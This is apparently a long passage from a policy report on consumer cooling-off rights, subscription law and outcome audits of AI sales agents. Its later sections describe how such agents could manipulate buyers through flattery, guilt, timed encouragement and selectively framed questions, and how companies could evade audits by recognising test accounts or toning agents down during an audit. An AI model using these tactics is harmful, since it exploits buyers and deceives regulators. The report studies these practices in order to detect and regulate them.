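Under most of the laws discussed so far, an authority has to prove something about the seller's conduct. Legislators can avoid much of the need for such proof by giving every buyer a way to correct a mistake, whoever caused it, though this also imposes costs on honest sellers. They can make buyers wait before a sale becomes final, let them return what they bought, show them how other customers fared, or require the company to ask them periodically whether they still want to pay.

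### What a month's wait does to an excited buyer

Loewenstein and colleagues added a cooling-off period to their model of the dealer who excites his customers. The customer pays now but can't take the product home until the second month, when she can still cancel for a full refund. By then she is less excited, so she has less excitement to project onto the future.

In the earlier example of a $300 product, the monthly value at which people bought was $8.18 too low. After a month's wait they decide with $10 of excitement instead of $20, and the difference falls to $4.09. The wait multiplies the original difference by γ, the fraction of excitement that survives the month:

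γ × αφδ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ)

A waiting period therefore works best when excitement fades quickly. If 90% of the excitement remained after each month, the difference would fall only from $4.74 to $4.26.

With the wait, the customer who would get $20 of value a month from the product cancels and gets her money back instead of losing $64. The customer who would get $28 a month was right to buy, but the wait makes her miss the first month's use and the period when she is most excited, together worth $48. At the same price, she loses $32 instead of gaining $16.

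The price will probably fall, however. Each extra dollar of first-month excitement now adds $2.66 to what a biased customer will pay, down from $5.91, so the dealer creates less hype and charges less. If the product costs almost nothing to make, as with software, his most profitable price drops from $300 to about $243 even before he cuts the hype. The $28 customer then ends up $25 ahead, which is better than without the wait. Loewenstein and colleagues expect a cooling-off period to do most good where feelings cool quickly and buyers lose little by starting late, but they do not claim that it is beneficial overall.

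Real cooling-off periods are much shorter than a month. If excitement halves every month, about 72% of it remains after 14 days, so a two-week wait would remove little more than a quarter of the mistake, and a three-day wait less than a tenth.

### Why neither a wait nor a return right always helps

Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, compare a mandatory wait with a right to return the product. In their model, buyers are either motivated or unmotivated, their motivation can change before the product arrives, and a single seller charges everyone the same price. With a mandatory wait, buyers confirm the purchase later but still have to guess how they will feel when they use the product, whereas a return right lets them decide after it arrives, when they know how they feel.

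Suppose a product is worth $100 to someone who is motivated when she uses it and $40 to someone who is not. Half of people are motivated at any time, so the product is worth $70 on average. With a projection bias of 0.5, motivated people expect it to be worth $85 and unmotivated people expect $55. The table shows what happens if the product costs $42 to make, ignoring any loss from delay.

| | Price | Who ends up with the product | Average result for each of them |
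|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | $85 | The half who were motivated when they bought | Loses $15 |
| **Mandatory wait** | $55 | Everyone | Gains $15 |
| **Return right** | $100 | The quarter who were motivated both times | Breaks even |

The wait helps most here because it makes selling only to excited people unprofitable. Half of them would cool off and cancel, so the seller earns more by lowering the price until everyone buys. The return right stops people from losing money, but the seller can still charge the full $100 to those who stay motivated.

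If the product costs $50 to make, the ranking reverses and a return right is better for buyers than a wait. Even with a wait, the seller charges $85 and sells only to people who are motivated both before and after it. These buyers lose $15 each on average, while buyers with a return right still break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller sells to everyone at $55 even without a rule, and neither policy makes buyers better off.

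A regulator may not know these costs in advance, but could learn from what happens after a rule takes effect. Michel and Stenzel show that the regulator can tell whether a mandatory wait helped buyers from the change in the number of sales alone, or from the change in price together with the share of buyers who confirm their purchase. A return right is harder to evaluate. If sales fall and the price rises, buyers are better off only if the seller had been exploiting excited buyers, rather than serving everyone. To tell which the seller had been doing, the regulator would also need to know the number of potential customers.

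These methods assume one price for everyone. A sales agent that varies its offers could treat some buyers better and others worse while total sales stayed the same, so a regulator would need separate figures for different groups of customers. Michel and Stenzel suggest that legislators could, when introducing a rule, require companies to collect the necessary data, which is much easier than reconstructing it later.

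### The rules in force

The main federal cooling-off rule in the United States does not cover chatbots. According to the FTC, it requires door-to-door sellers to tell customers that they can cancel within three business days. An FTC leaflet (2019) says the rule applies to sales of $25 or more at home and $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms or fairgrounds, but not to sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. A companion chatbot that starts a conversation with someone at home is much like a door-to-door seller, but its offer is legally an online sale.

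EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. A buyer who asked for a service to start immediately pays for the days before she withdrew. People who wanted to withdraw often used to have to search for forms, write emails or find their way through customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. Since June 19, 2026, companies have had to provide a prominent withdrawal function on their website or app, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The customer presses a clearly labeled button and then confirms. The requirement doesn't cover bespoke or perishable goods, or contracts made by phone or email. A company whose voice agent sells by telephone would therefore not need the button, though the buyer could still withdraw.

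The United Kingdom also has a 14-day right to cancel and is about to extend it for subscriptions. Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues* (2026) explains that customers will get a second 14-day period when a free trial becomes a paid plan or a long-term contract renews. Customers who cancel during that period will receive a proportionate refund, according to Bristows' *UK government confirms new subscription contracts rules for Spring 2027*. The EU has no equivalent. In *Sofatutor* (2023), its Court of Justice held that if the company made the later price clear, a subscriber whose free trial becomes a paid plan normally has only one right to withdraw, at the beginning.

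According to Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*, British companies will also have to send customers reminders of renewal payments at six-month intervals, with an additional, earlier reminder before a contract renews for a year or more. Each reminder must state the date and amount of the payment, any price increase, and that the customer will owe the money unless she ends the contract (DWF's *Subscription contracts preparing for change in 2026*).

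After two delays, businesses had expected these rules in spring 2027. In August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham brought the start forward to January, because many people take out subscriptions then. Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, reports government estimates that Britons have about 155 million subscriptions and spend £1.6 billion a year on ones they don't want. The draft text of *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date, but Parliament had not yet approved the regulations in early December. The rules will not apply to contracts that people sign before the start date.

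| | US cooling-off rule | EU withdrawal right | UK rules planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to cancel** | 3 business days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Covers a sale by chatbot** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **New period at renewal** | No | Usually not | Yes, after trials and for long contracts |
| **Renewal reminders** | No | Proposed | Yes |

### Why few buyers may change their minds

There is little good evidence on how often people use these rights. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses covered by cooling-off rules and found that cancellations were rare at most of them. Low numbers could mean that most buyers were content, or that dissatisfied buyers did nothing. Even in the book experiment, where reversing the choice was effortless, only about one in six of the persuaded readers who had kept their book gave it up later. Those readers received an explanation and a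 direct question, which people with a withdrawal right normally don't get.

*The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* argues that cooling-off periods can encourage sellers to use stronger persuasion, because they need an effect that outlasts the period. People like to act consistently with what they have already done, and cancelling takes some effort, so keeping the product is easier. Some sales organizations have responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill out the agreement themselves, which makes them feel more committed to it. The paper predicts that too few people will cancel, but does not measure how many do.

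The paper proposes reversing the default, so that the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it after the cooling-off period. It compares this with German law on minors, whose contracts generally depend on a parent's or guardian's consent. The buyer's future self would take the guardian's place. A buyer who had lost interest would not need to do anything. But some people who want the product would forget to confirm, and companies would have to hold buyers' money or orders for two weeks.

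### What happened when payment cards expired

The best evidence that subscribers lose money by doing nothing comes from payment card replacements. When a bank replaces a card, subscribers usually have to enter the new details or lose the service, so they must actively decide whether to continue. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a large US card network to study ten popular services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, each with a card replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

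The share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month during the two months around a card replacement, compared with 2 points a month normally. Subscribers' spending on groceries and gas soon returned to its earlier level on the new card, so they had not simply switched to another one. In a Danish study the researchers cite, subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel.

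To estimate what this is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues modeled how much subscribers value a service from month to month:

v(t) = ρ v(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here v(t) is the service's value to a subscriber in month t minus its price, ρ measures how much of last month's net value carries over, and ε(t) is a random change. An attentive subscriber cancels as soon as v falls below zero. In one version of the model, people think about the subscription only in some months, and the model fits the data best if they do so in about 18% of months on average. In another version, they always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance.

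Inattention raised subscription services' revenue by an average of 87% compared with perfectly attentive customers, and the cost of switching raised it by 120%. In the inattention model, the increase ranged from 14% to 230% across services. Subscribers to the service at the top of that range stayed for an average of 14.2 months, but would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had been attentive every month. The effect was stronger among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

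Einav and colleagues simulated a rule under which subscriptions end every six months unless the customer actively renews. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other model. A monthly check would remove all of it, but would annoy people who like not thinking about their subscriptions.

These estimates have important limits. The simulation keeps prices and the initial group of subscribers fixed, although a company might charge more if its customers left sooner. People also partly foresee their inertia. In a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, fewer readers signed up for a newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically. About 20% of subscribers who stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study period, so some may have lapsed by mistake.

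The card study also doesn't measure a satisfaction gap, since a subscriber can correctly predict how much she will enjoy a service and still forget to cancel it. The sample excludes annual plans, so the results are more relevant to the companion upgrade than to the fitness plan. Britain's reminders are weaker than the simulated rule because the subscription continues if the customer ignores the email.

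Einav and colleagues suggest requiring active renewal only for accounts that have been dormant for some time. Regular users would not have to do anything, and a fitness company can already see from its app data who has stopped training. For a prepaid plan, such a rule could require the company to write to customers after four weeks without a workout and offer to refund the remaining months. But for customers who pay in advance to motivate themselves, a refund offer would remove the pressure they wanted.

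### Telling buyers how other customers fared

A buyer can also correct her forecast before paying if she learns what happened to people like her. Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009) tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man than when they had information about the man himself. A second experiment, about receiving an evaluation from a peer, had the same result.

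Participants in the experiments expected information about an event to be more useful than someone else's reaction to it, so buyers may ignore a usage figure even when it would help them. The experiments tested students at the same university on their reactions to brief events. One contented gym-goer's report is a weaker guide to a year of training, because people's use of a gym varies so much.

A useful disclosure would therefore describe many customers and connect their behavior to the price. The fitness company could show how many people who bought the annual plan last January were still training in March, June and September. It could add that the plan is cheaper than paying $30 a month only for those who would otherwise pay for more than eight months. The definition of "training" matters because counting everyone who opened the app would inflate the figures. The choice of comparison group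 also matters because members who renew for a third year train far more than first-time buyers.

The company's own forecast would be more informative, since it uses the buyer's history. A buyer who has abandoned two plans could learn that she will probably quit, and one who trained throughout last year could find the forecast reassuring. But a discouraging forecast can make a customer quit or never start, and so seem to come true. Companies might also stop making forecasts to avoid disclosing them, or disclose only the ones that help sales.

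The best compromise is probably to require companies to disclose figures about past customers for any long prepaid plan, and to disclose their forecast for the individual buyer only if they use it to decide what to offer or when. A company that relies on the forecast to choose its sales pitch can hardly object that it is too unreliable to show the buyer. Before imposing this widely, a regulator should test whether people who see the figures choose differently and are more satisfied later.

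### How an agent could talk buyers out of using these rights

An AI sales agent can argue against a usage figure instead of hiding it the way a web page might. If a customer reads that most buyers quit by March, the agent can reply, "Most people don't have your reasons." This reply is flattering, hard to disprove and likely to appeal to someone who already thinks she is an exception.

After the sale, the agent can keep the buyer enthusiastic until the cooling-off period ends. It might congratulate her after each workout, have her write down her goals and schedule sessions for February. These messages may help her train, so they are difficult to prohibit. But if the company's records showed that the encouragement stopped on day 15, just after a 14-day cooling-off period, that would suggest it was meant to prevent cancellation.

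An agent may also persuade a customer to give up the cooling-off right. Under the UK's draft rules, a buyer of purely digital content loses the initial cooling-off right once supply begins if she has expressly consented and acknowledged the loss, according to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*. An agent could seek that consent when it asks, "Shall we start your first workout now?" The company should have to request consent separately, in fixed wording, and the agent should present starting after the cooling-off period as an equal option.

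The EU's withdrawal button lets a customer leave without discussing her reasons, but it helps less if she first tells the agent she wants to leave. Companion apps already respond to ordinary goodbyes with guilt and hints, and could do the same when someone mentions a refund. A simple rule would require the agent to answer any such message with only the button. Renewal checks need similar protection, including control over their timing, because a company that asks the fitness customer to renew in the first week of January will probably find her excited again.

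### The tools applied to the three sales

None of the existing rights would help the fitness customer much. In the EU or the UK, she could cancel a plan bought on January 2 until about January 16, but the company expects her to train until early February. Britain's new renewal cooling-off period would let her recover most of a second $240 payment, but not the first. Because she pays nothing between purchase and renewal, she wouldn't receive a six-monthly reminder until the year was nearly over. She would benefit more from seeing how long past customers kept training, or from a refund for unused months when she stops. A mandatory one-month wait would also protect her, but it would keep every other customer from training in January. Letting people start on a monthly plan and offering the annual one in March would protect her nearly as well without the delay.

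For the companion upgrade, it could be enough to delay the sale until the next day, when the user would no longer be saying goodbye to the chatbot and would perhaps feel less lonely. She would lose one evening of the better service, although that may be the evening when she most wants it. Renewal checks every six months would help if she forgot about the charge. Checks triggered by inactivity would not help, because she may talk to the chatbot every night and still feel no closer to it. Usage figures could mislead her for the same reason, so the company would have to report instead whether people who upgraded felt less lonely a few months later.

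A shopper who regrets buying a sponsored blender can return it within 14 days in Europe, though the seller may deduct some money if she used it more than she needed to test it. In the United States, whether she can return it depends on the shop's policy. A right to return the blender doesn't help her if she never learns that another one would have suited her better. It would help her more if the assistant had to show the same return and satisfaction figures for the sponsored blender and its rivals, side by side, before giving its opinion. The assistant could not then easily praise a blender that many buyers had sent back.

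## What an audit would have to measure and inspect

A regulator could read every message from the fitness company's agent and find nothing wrong with any of them. Learning whether the agent leaves customers worse off requires an outcome audit, which compares how they fare with how similar people fare after dealing with a neutral version of the agent.

### Following buyers for 90 days

The auditor randomly assigns users to the live agent or the neutral one, and could build on the randomized design in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. When users buy a product, the auditor asks how often they expect to use it and how much they expect to enjoy it. After 30 and 90 days, the auditor checks how much they have used it, asks them to rate it on the same scale, and finds out whether they want to keep it. The best test of whether they want to keep it is to offer them real money to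 give it up, but the amount matters. In that paper's pilot, almost everyone gave up their book for $2.

For the fitness plan, the auditor should measure satisfaction at the later date, because the company expects the customer to train for five weeks and she would probably still look satisfied after 30 days. The companion chatbot user's second payment is due after about a month, which will show whether she is willing to continue. The auditor should also ask whether she feels closer to the chatbot, since frequent use alone wouldn't show this.

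The auditor has to randomly assign users to groups when they open the app, before the agent decides whether and when to make an offer. If the auditor waited until the offer, both groups would consist of people the company had already picked out as excited, and the audit would miss the effect of timing the offer to their mood.

The neutral agent should have as much product information as the live agent, describe every plan and have no sales target. The auditor should write the neutral agent's instructions, because a company could make its live agent look good by comparing it with one that confuses people.

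Sponsored recommendations need a slightly different comparison, because most people who want a blender will buy one from either agent, and a shopper steered away from a better blender may still be happy with the one she bought. The auditor should therefore compare what each agent's buyers paid, how satisfied they were, and how far their experience fell short of their expectations.

### What average regret hides

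Suppose 1,000 users talk to each agent, and the auditor counts buyers who say after 90 days that they would not buy again.

| | Neutral agent | Live agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buyers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Buyers who regret it | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Buyers who don't | 80 | 130 | 50 |
| Average regret | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The average makes the live agent look moderately worse. But about 100 of its 200 customers would have bought from the neutral agent too, and they dilute the result. To estimate regret among the extra buyers, the auditor divides the increase in regretful buyers by the increase in buyers:

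(70 − 20) / (200 − 100) = 50%

Half the people the live agent persuaded wish they hadn't bought, but a fair audit also has to count the half who are glad they did. If all 100 would otherwise have taken the $30 monthly plan, 50 who quit after five weeks would lose $9,000 in total, and 50 who trained all year would save $6,000.

The estimate assumes that customers who would have bought from the neutral agent still buy from the live one and end up equally satisfied. This could be wrong. If the live agent's hype raised regret among those 100 customers from 20% to 30%, only 40 of the extra buyers would regret their purchase. The auditor can check part of the assumption by testing whether the live agent sells people a different plan from the one they would have chosen anyway.

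An audit needs more users to detect a smaller effect. The safest measure is regretful buyers as a share of all users, because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the buyers in each group may still differ. In the example, where the shares are 7% and 2%, an audit would need about 270 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 3% and 2% would take about 3,800 per group.

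Estimating regret among the extra buyers is harder than showing some harm. Even with 1,000 users per group, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 17 points.

### Inspecting the agent

An outcome audit can show that buyers fare worse without showing why. To find the cause, the auditor needs material the company already has, starting with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An instruction to mention the monthly plan only when a customer asks would be strong evidence. A harmless prompt would prove much less, because a model can learn the same behavior in training.

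The auditor should find out what the company rewarded during training. An agent that earns a point for every sale and loses nothing when a customer quits will learn whatever closes sales. If the company deducts points for refunds within 14 days, the agent may learn to keep customers happy for 14 days. A reward based on use after three months would favor recommending plans that people keep using.

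Companies also run A/B tests, which compare different versions of an agent on customers. The results show which measures the company watched and what it did when they conflicted. If the company launched a version that sold more plans in the test but whose customers quit sooner, its managers can hardly claim they didn't know about the earlier departures.

Some companies will set the timing of offers with written rules, such as offering an upgrade when a user says goodbye. Where the agent has learned its own timing, the auditor can examine what users wrote just before each offer.

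The auditor should check how accurately the company forecasts use or cancellation, then whether those forecasts affect what the agent offers. Suppose customers with similar questions and budgets hear about the monthly plan 90% of the time if the company expects them to stay, and 40% of the time if it expects them to quit. That would be good evidence of targeting, even if nobody at the company had written a rule telling the agent to do this.

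An audit needs logs that connect each conversation to the version of the agent, the offer, the payment and the customer's later use of the product. If a company deletes its chats after a month, it can't show what it told a customer who complains three months later.

The FTC has already drafted much of a suitable request for evidence. Its *Order to File a Special Report*, sent to companies with companion chatbots in September 2025, gave them 45 days to explain how they make money from users, how they train and test their products, and which system prompts shape their most popular characters. It also asked for their research on engagement, including A/B tests, and the kinds of inferences they draw from users' chats. The order covers complaints in detail but does not ask whether subscribers who never complain are satisfied. It also does not specifically request forecasts of how long subscribers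 will stay, though companies might disclose some when answering the question about inferences.

### Simulated buyers in different moods

Auditors can also test an agent by having software pose as customers. To see whether it exploits excitement, they could create pairs of buyers with the same budget, exercise history and questions. One writes excitedly on the evening she makes her resolution, and the other calmly compares plans over lunch. For the companion, one user could say goodbye because she is going to bed alone and the other because friends have arrived. For the shopping assistant, auditors would change only which blender has a sponsor.

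A good agent may well congratulate an excited customer, but it is a problem if she gets a worse offer or less information than a calm one. About 200 conversations in each mood would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in how often the agent mentions the monthly plan.

The wording of a buyer's request can greatly affect the results. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, averaged over ten open models. Simulated buyers should therefore write the way real customers do.

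An audit would also have to check the questions the agent asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built an artificial shopping task in which one model asked the shopper a question and another, which didn't know who the sponsor was, recommended a product. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%.

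In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but the first is better on another feature and the second is more comfortable. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers answer "comfort" and get the second pair, although one of them cares far more about the feature that the question left out. Their conversations are identical, but that shopper got the wrong headphones. An AI judge checked whether 20 recommendations fitted the visible answers and approved them all, including five that left the simulated shopper clearly worse off. A separate check on what the questions covered flagged all 20.

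Li used only 40 artificial cases, and merely telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product changed no recommendations. The experiment shows that a careful reader could miss such steering, but not that companies use it.

Simulated buyers are also poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, objected less when things went wrong and often gave more favorable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a test on 31,865 real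 shopping sessions in which models given only instructions predicted shoppers' next actions poorly.

These weaknesses matter a great deal if the auditor wants to know whether an excited customer would buy, but less if the auditor only wants to know what the agent says to her. No simulation can show whether she would still be training in March.

### What the published benchmarks measure

Researchers have published several standard tests of manipulative or sponsored behavior since 2025. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke dark patterns and found them in 48% of the replies. In the category closest to the companion upgrade, where a chatbot tries to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back, the rate was 77%. But these models are now old, each gave only one reply per prompt, and the researchers could not test the private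 system prompts that companies use in their products, which may be the main influence on a sales agent's behavior.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) includes the closest match to the sponsored recommendation, a test with overpriced flights. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to poorer ones (49%).

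A model that does well on one measure can do badly on another. In a second experiment, users asked to book a flight with an airline that had no sponsorship deal. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. An audit that tested only which flight a model recommended would have missed this. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies should test each model separately before using it for advertising.

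Small technical choices can also change a benchmark's results. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments and first found a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%. The model judging the replies had used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the software recorded every case as unclear. Auditors should therefore publish their code and keep every reply so that others can find such errors.

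*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that shop for their users against tricks such as false claims of scarcity. Its results were in the same direction as those of an earlier study, but the effect differed in size. Regulators should be cautious about applying a percentage from any of these benchmarks to a real shop.

Another group of benchmarks tests how well agents sell. Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *SmartSalesBench*, had AI agents try to sell Samsung phones to simulated buyers with built-in objections. One buyer, Meena, fears paying for features she won't use. Showing her how she might use them in everyday life makes her more willing to buy. The agents made a sale in 44.4% of the baseline conversations and 16.1% of those limited to five turns. A conversation counts as a success once the buyer agrees to purchase, so agents get no credit for finding out whether Meena was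 right to hesitate. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) also measures selling skill, and acknowledges that the quality of its simulated customers limits what it can measure.

An audit would have to measure how an agent changes people's beliefs and behavior, as well as count its manipulative phrases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did. The results also differed between countries and between subjects such as health and finance, so an agent that passes a test on investment advice with people in London could still do harm when it sells fitness plans in Ohio.

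### Matching evidence to the law

The legal tests require an authority to prove different things, so it may not need a full audit. The table lists the evidence that would help prove each element.

| Legal test | What the authority must prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception (FTC)** | Reasonable consumers are likely to be misled | Logs, surveys of what users understood, usage data that contradict the agent's claims |
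| | The point is material | A/B tests showing that the wording changes sales |
| **ROSCA** | The seller did not disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details | Logs with times, screenshots of what the buyer saw |
| | Or it lacked express informed consent | The question the buyer answered, tests of whether buyers knew the charge would recur |
| | Or it had no simple way to cancel | Trial cancellations, numbers of people who start cancelling and give up |
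| | For civil penalties, it knew or should have known | Complaints, internal messages, test results |
| **Unfairness (FTC)** | Substantial injury | Outcome audit: extra regretful buyers and what they lost |
| | Consumers could not reasonably avoid it | Tests of whether buyers choose differently after seeing their forecasts |
| | Benefits do not outweigh it | Gains to satisfied extra buyers, cost of disclosure |
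| **Abusiveness (any one ground)** | Interference with understanding | Tests of what buyers understand after talking to each agent |
| | Unreasonable advantage of a lack of understanding | Buyers' predictions beside the company's forecasts, records of who got which offer |
| | Unreasonable advantage of an inability to protect oneself | Timing rules, inferences about mood, repeated offers after a refusal |
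| | Unreasonable advantage of reasonable reliance | Claims to be impartial, sponsors' contracts, system prompts |
| **EU and UK general clause** | Breach of professional diligence | Evidence that the company hid suitable plans or ignored known harm |
| | Material distortion of the average consumer's choice | Outcome audit: different choices with each agent |
| **EU and UK specific rules (either one)** | A misleading practice that affects the buyer's decision | Logs, paired tests with and without a sponsor |
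| | An aggressive practice that affects the buyer's decision | Logs of pressure, timing rules, what the company knew about the user |
| **AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)** | A manipulative or deceptive technique | System prompts, training rewards, logs |
| | It impaired and changed the decision | Outcome audit, tests of understanding |
| | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Longer follow-up of money, health and dependence |
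| **AI Act, Article 5(1)(b)** | Exploitation of age, disability or a social or economic situation | User profiles, separate results for vulnerable groups |
| | It distorted behavior and caused significant harm, or was likely to | Outcome audit and longer follow-up for those groups |
| **Rights to withdraw** | The company denied or obstructed them | Trial purchases, refund records, the agent's replies to refund requests |

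None of these tests requires proof of a satisfaction gap. An outcome audit is most useful in unfairness cases, distortion cases under European law and AI Act cases, because the authority has to show what the agent caused. Deception and ROSCA cases depend more on what the company said and when, so an investigator can often prove them from logs and existing experiments.

### Who can demand the evidence

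In the United States, the FTC can obtain most of the existing records. Its main tool in a consumer investigation is the civil investigative demand, a formal order for evidence. The FTC can issue one before it brings a case, to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant information (U.S. Code, 2011), so it could question both the fitness company and the firm that built its agent. A demand can cover documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

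The FTC is already using its powers to investigate possible consumer harms at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Washenko (2026) reported on October 15 in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That article and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) both call the orders subpoenas, but the FTC's consumer protection bureau has to use civil investigative demands when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation concerns safety incidents rather than sales.

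Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It voted 3–0 to send its companion-chatbot order to seven companies under this section. In October 2026, it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of personalized pricing (FTC, 2026). In a similar study of sales agents, the FTC could ask whether companies also use personal data to choose which product to offer and when.

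Both powers are designed to obtain information, and they don't clearly allow the FTC to make a company give some of its users a neutral agent and follow them for 90 days. The agency could get such an experiment through a settlement in which the company agreed to run it and pay an independent monitor, much as Amazon pays a supervisor to oversee its refunds.

In the European Union, national consumer authorities can demand relevant data and make test purchases under a false identity. The Digital Services Act adds stronger powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can require these companies to explain their algorithms and give access to their data, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. The companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The risks they must assess include threats to consumer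 protection, so an auditor could reasonably examine a marketplace's shopping assistant. These rules would not cover a separate fitness app.

The UK's CMA can require companies to hand over information in a consumer investigation, fine those that refuse, and make test purchases. Under its separate regime for the most powerful digital firms, it can also require a designated company to change its usual conduct or carry out a specified test, which could include a randomized comparison. That power is for the CMA's competition work and covers very few companies. Extending it to consumer law would be the most direct way to let a regulator order an outcome audit.

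### Cost, privacy and cheating

An outcome audit takes a long time but need not be expensive. With 3,800 users per group and the purchase rates in the example, the auditor would have about 1,140 buyers to survey. Paying each of them $20 would cost about $23,000. The company would lose more than that, about $91,000 in revenue, because the neutral agent would sell 380 fewer annual plans. It would reasonably object to that loss if most of the extra buyers turned out to be satisfied.

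A permanent comparison group would be cheaper. If 100,000 people talk to the agent each year, the company could give 1,600 of them the neutral version and everyone else the live one. That would be enough to distinguish a regret rate of 3% from one of 2%, if the auditor measured regret from records that exist for every buyer, such as refunds or disuse. A permanent group would also make cheating harder. A company that knew the dates of an audit could tone down its agent until the audit was over, but with a permanent group the auditor could choose afterwards which months to examine.

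Companies could cheat in other ways. An agent might recognize an auditor's test accounts because they have no history, so auditors should build up accounts over several weeks or recruit real customers. A company might send participants encouraging messages until the day-90 follow-up and then stop. The auditor can prevent this by varying the follow-up dates and keeping them secret. If the encouragement keeps people training, the company should give it to everyone.

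The survey can affect the results. Someone asked to write down how often she will train in March may reconsider and choose the monthly plan. The auditor should therefore survey only half of the buyers in each group, after they have paid, and check whether they later behave differently from the rest. The questions should be about the product rather than happiness in general, since the dispute over impact bias showed how much that wording matters. The sales agent should not ask them, because a customer may be reluctant to disappoint a chatbot that has been encouraging her.

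People who drop out are a bigger problem, because those who have stopped training may also stop answering emails. Suppose half of the live agent's 70 regretful buyers reply to the final survey, compared with 80% of the 130 satisfied ones. The measured regret rate would then be 25% instead of the true 35%. Without assumptions about the missing buyers, the auditor could conclude only that the true rate was between 18% and 48%. Paying a random sample of the missing buyers more to respond would narrow that range. Usage and refund records also help, since they cover everyone.

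An audit also creates privacy risks, particularly for users who have confided in a companion chatbot. The auditor rarely needs their names or full conversations. It can run its analysis on the company's computers, take only totals off-site, and read a small sample of chats from users who have agreed. An audit should not require a company to infer which users are lonely if it doesn't already do so.

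An auditor that depends on the company it audits for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Digital Services Act bars an auditor from accepting a fee that depends on the result, from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, and from selling it related services in the year before or after an audit. These rules are sensible, but the company still picks its own auditor. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that all the companies pay into.

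### A threshold for small firms

A yoga studio with 2,000 customers can't run a useful outcome audit. Even if every customer took part, the audit could not reliably distinguish 3% from 2%. Regulators could reserve the full audit for companies whose sales agents talk to at least 100,000 people a year. At that size, a comparison group of 2% of users would be large enough, and the other 98% would notice no change. The 100,000 threshold is a judgment, and regulators should revise it once they know what the first audits cost.

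Smaller companies could keep their prompts, logs and test results for two years and report how many buyers of long prepaid plans were still using them after 90 days. The regulator could give these companies a free set of simulated buyers to run whenever they make a major change to the agent. The regulator should still be able to order a full audit when a small company attracts many complaints, uses forecasts about individuals to choose its offers, or sells companionship to lonely people or children, because in those cases it can do serious harm to each customer.

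Many small firms, such as gyms, will rent the same agent from a supplier. The supplier could pool results from hundreds of gyms and run one audit large enough to detect a problem that no gym could find alone. The gyms could share the cost, and each would have to check only the instructions and offers it had added itself.
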